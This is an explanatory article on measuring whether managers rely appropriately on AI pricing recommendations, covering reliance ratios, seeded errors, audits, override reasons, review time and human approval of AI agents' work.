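A firm that knows a manager's first price, the recommended price and the final price can ask whether she changed her mind in the right cases. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to score this. It leaves out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, then sorts the rest by whose answer was right and whether the person kept their own answer or switched to the AI's.

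Two ratios summarise the result. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

Suppose a manager first prices 100 flats on her own, and her price matches the software's for 60 of them. For the other 40, a later check finds that the software was right 30 times and she was right 10 times. She switches to the software's price in 24 of the 30 cases where it was right and in 6 of the 10 where she was right. Her relative AI reliance is 80 percent (24 of 30), and her relative self-reliance is 40 percent (4 of 10). Her acceptance rate is 90 percent, because she charges the recommended price for the 60 flats where they agreed and the 30 where she switched.

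Guo and colleagues' method also accounts for the cost of mistakes. Suppose the right price earns $10 more than the wrong one. In the 40 disagreements, the manager would have gained $300 by always accepting the software's price and $100 by always keeping her own. The larger amount, $300, is the baseline that a combination of person and software should beat. The benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two prices with the information available, which is $400 if that information always reveals the right choice.

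This manager gained only $280, so the firm would have gained more by accepting every recommendation. A second manager started from the same initial prices and switched in all 30 cases where the software was right and in 6 of the 10 where it was wrong.

| | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 96% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 40% |
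| Gain from the 40 disagreements | $280 | $340 |
| Loss from following too often or too seldom | $0 | $60 |
| Loss from following in the wrong cases | $120 | $0 |

The first manager accepted 30 of the 40 disputed recommendations, as many as an ideal decision-maker would have, but some of them were the wrong ones. The second accepted 36, which was too many, but she chose as well as anyone accepting 36 could. Telling the first manager to accept fewer would not solve her problem, because she needs help recognising which recommendations are bad. The second should accept fewer, provided she keeps choosing as well as she does now.

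It helps to compare the baseline with the benchmark before judging managers' decisions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people used an AI to spot fake hotel reviews. They found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' opinions. If managers' own prices almost never beat the software's, having managers review its recommendations will add little, however careful they are.

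A firm also needs both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, because a change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found that people switched to correct advice more often when the explanation included examples than when it only listed the features behind the advice. But people who saw examples were worse at keeping their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The size of both effects was uncertain, with intervals running from about 1 percent or less to 25 percent or more.

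Low self-reliance isn't always the person's fault. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which follow no pattern. If all of a model's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow either the person or the model, whichever is right more often. The ratios also leave out cases where the manager and the software made the same mistake, so they can't show whether the two tend to fail in the same situations.

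Researchers haven't settled on one way to measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, found little research on whether they are valid across different fields. With prices, it is also hard to tell which one was right, because the firm sees the profit only at the price it charged.

### What daily records can show

A manager who checks recommendations should accept fewer of them when the software has made a large mistake. A firm can test for this by measuring the software's forecast errors afterwards and comparing the acceptance rates for small and large errors.

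Suppose two managers each receive 1,000 recommendations and accept 94 percent.

| Forecast error, measured later | Recommendations | Careful manager accepts | Inattentive manager accepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 5% | 700 | 98% | 94% |
| 5% to 15% | 200 | 92% | 94% |
| Over 15% | 100 | 70% | 94% |

The careful manager's acceptance rate falls as the errors grow, while the other manager's stays the same. In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants' acceptance rate barely changed as the errors grew.

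The comparison can mislead because an override changes sales. Suppose the software forecasts 10 new leases at a rent of $2,000, but the manager charges $1,900 and gets 14. The forecast looks wrong, although it may have been right for $2,000. Overridden cases would then tend to show large errors even if the manager overrode at random, and the manager would seem to have picked out the software's mistakes. To avoid this, the firm should have the model forecast sales at the price the manager charged and compare that forecast with actual sales.

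A flat pattern can also appear when the manager had no way to spot the errors. If a storm closes the airport, the hotel's forecast will be far too high, but nobody could have known that when she accepted the price two weeks earlier. A fair comparison uses only errors she could have recognised at the time, and somebody has to judge which ones those were.

A firm can audit accepted recommendations to look for errors that nobody overrode. It draws a random sample of accepted prices, including those that took effect automatically. It then asks an experienced auditor to price the same cases again with plenty of time, using only information available on the original day. The auditor shouldn't see the recommendation or the price charged, because either could influence her.

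In the earlier example, the careful manager passed 10 errors among 941 accepted recommendations, or 1.1 percent, and the random manager passed 47, or 5 percent. An auditor who checked 100 acceptances from each would find about one error for the first and five for the second, too few to tell the managers apart reliably. If she checked 300, she would find about three and 15. Even if she found no errors in 100, as many as 3 percent of all accepted prices could still be wrong. She may also miss some errors, especially if her information comes from the same faulty feed.

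Auditors can't detect some pricing errors because nobody knows the best price. The firm can look for these errors by changing accepted prices at random and measuring profit. For example, the coats that cost a shop $100 each earn the most at $150, but the software might recommend $142.50 and the manager might accept. The shop then raises the price by 5 percent for some similar coats and lowers it by 5 percent for others. For every $5,000 of profit possible at the best price, the shop earns almost exactly $5,000 at the higher price but about $4,812 at the lower one. If the software had recommended $150, the same changes would have produced almost equal profits of $4,967 and $4,957.

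A clear gap between the two groups therefore shows that the accepted prices are too low or too high. The test costs only about 1 percent of the profit on the coats involved. But sales of individual products are noisy, so the shop would need thousands of products, and the result applies to the recommendations on average, not to any single one.

A firm also learns more from overrides when it sorts them by reason. Suppose a retailer blocks some overrides at random, as Zalando did, and finds that the average override adds €10. Of 200 overrides, the 50 attributed to a local event add €70 each, while the 150 attributed only to a feeling that the price was wrong lose €10 each. The average alone doesn't show this difference. Once the retailer sees it, it could keep allowing the first kind and ask for more evidence before allowing the second.

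These groups can be small, so a few lucky products may make a reason look better than it is. Managers may also learn which reasons the firm approves of and start giving them for every override. The firm can guard against this by checking some of the reasons, since events like festivals and street closures can be verified.

### Review time, written reasons and target rates

Review time can show that a manager didn't check prices carefully, but not that she did. If she approves 300 prices in four minutes, she has spent less than a second on each, so she can't have considered them individually, though she may have scanned the list for odd ones. If she takes an hour, she may have studied the prices or been doing something else. Even time spent checking doesn't help if the check is the wrong one. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests that could not have exposed the defect.

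Written reasons are more useful if the firm compares them with the facts. A colleague can confirm a note such as "roadworks outside until June", while "market conditions" could accompany any price. The firm could also ask for reasons for a random sample of accepted recommendations. A fluent answer still doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the recommendation, because she can write it after she has decided.

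Managers can meet a target for overrides without catching more wrong recommendations. Suppose a firm sets a target of 6 percent to prove that its managers are paying attention, and only 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careful manager catches 8 of them and overrides 20 sound ones, so her override rate is 2.8 percent. She needs 32 more overrides to reach the target, and the easiest way to get them is to change sound prices by just enough to count. If the recommended rent is $2,000 and changes of up to 1 percent count as acceptances, she could charge $1,979.

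She would now meet the target without catching any more errors. Her false override rate would rise from 2 to about 5 percent, and the firm would lose a little money on each extra override. An acceptance target has the opposite effect, since it rewards her for accepting doubtful prices.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The law applies to better measures too. If managers earned bonuses for catching seeded errors, they would learn to recognise the typical seeded error, and their detection rate would rise faster than their ability to find real errors. A firm that wants reliable figures should use them mainly to improve the screen, the workload and the training, and should keep changing the errors it plants.

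### When people approve an AI agent's work

People increasingly review the work of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as changing code or answering a customer's request. Some agents ask a person to approve each important action, and others finish the task alone. A completed task may therefore mean that a person approved the work or that nobody looked at it.

Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, proposes that companies record what happened to each piece of an agent's work. He distinguishes five outcomes:

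- The agent finished without anyone reviewing its work.
- A person reviewed the work and accepted it.
- A person replaced it with their own answer.
- The agent passed the task to a person, as its design required.
- Someone or something stopped the task before it was complete.

The first two outcomes both look like success in a record that counts only completed tasks. The system's design determines which one is desirable. A growing share of unreviewed work suggests that staff are bypassing the review if the company meant them to review everything, but it may mean that the agent is working as intended if the company built it to work alone.

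Young describes a pattern he calls rubber-stamping, in which agents complete a large share of work on their own while the rate of review falls. A company that tracked only usage would see many completed tasks, few requests for help and no overrides, and would probably be pleased. He contrasts this with a team that uses an agent heavily but keeps replacing its good answers. That team would also look successful by its usage figures, although the agent is saving it little work.

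Young's categories help, but they don't solve the main problem with acceptance rates. "Reviewed and accepted" includes both a person who read every line of a proposed change and one who clicked "approve" without reading it. The categories can show that a review step took place, but a company would still need something like seeded errors to learn whether the review could have stopped a bad action.

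The proposal is also untested. Young built software for another part of his method and tested it with simulated users, but he only specified the five outcomes. One obstacle is that a company's systems often don't connect an agent's output with people's later changes to it. If an employee deletes an agent's paragraph two days later and writes her own, the systems may record an accepted task and an unrelated edit.

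There are also no good figures for a normal override rate. The closest Young found come from hospitals, where clinicians override about 90 percent of computer alerts in pooled studies, with individual results from 49 to 96 percent. Dismissing an alert that interrupts other work is a different decision from rejecting work one has asked for, so these figures are a poor standard for agents. Companies that sell customer service agents claim that between 40 and 85 percent of cases need no human help, but they define a resolved case differently from one another.

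Seeded errors would work for agents much as they do for prices. A company could plant a proposed action that would delete the wrong file, wait for the reviewer's decision, and block the action if she approves it. Blocking matters more for agents than for prices because some actions are hard to undo.

The company should also measure the approval rate for risky actions separately. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times, 990 times to read harmless files and 10 times to delete something, and five of the deletions would be mistakes. A reviewer who approves everything has an approval rate of 100 percent, and one who rejects only the five mistakes has a rate of 99.5 percent. For deletions alone, their rates are 100 and 50 percent.

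### The measures compared

| Measure | What it shows | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Detection rate for the kinds of error planted | Moderate: needs a reliable block and time to collect enough cases | The errors may be too easy, too frequent or unlike real ones |
| Checked sound cases | False override rate | Moderate: someone must first establish that they are sound | The checker may have missed something the reviewer knew |
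| Pricing before seeing the recommendation | Agreement, and influence as weight of advice | Low to moderate: takes managers' time | The first price may already reflect past recommendations |
| Random choice between two model versions | Average influence of the recommendation | Moderate: needs two defensible versions | A small effect can come from careful judgment or from ignoring the software |
| Decisions during a past fault | Whether people followed wrong recommendations | Low if the records survive | Covers only the faults that occurred |
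| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Whether people switch in the right cases | High: needs first prices and a later judgment of who was right | Leaves out errors that the person and the software share |
| Acceptance by size of forecast error | Whether overrides follow the software's mistakes | Low | The override itself changes sales, and some errors were unforeseeable |
| Audit of accepted cases | Errors that nobody overrode | Moderate to high: needs skilled time | Small samples miss rare errors, and the auditor may share a blind spot |
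| Random changes to accepted prices | Whether accepted prices are too high or too low on average | Moderate: a little profit and many products | Says little about any single price |
| Value of overrides by reason | Which kinds of private information add profit | High: needs an experiment and honest reasons | Small groups, and reasons chosen to win approval |
| Review time | When a careful check was impossible | Very low | A long review may include no useful check |
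| Written reasons | Which facts the reviewer says she used | Low for the firm, but makes declining harder | She can write them after deciding |
| Outcomes of an AI agent's work | Whether work went through review or around it | Moderate: needs linked records | An approval may still be a click without reading |
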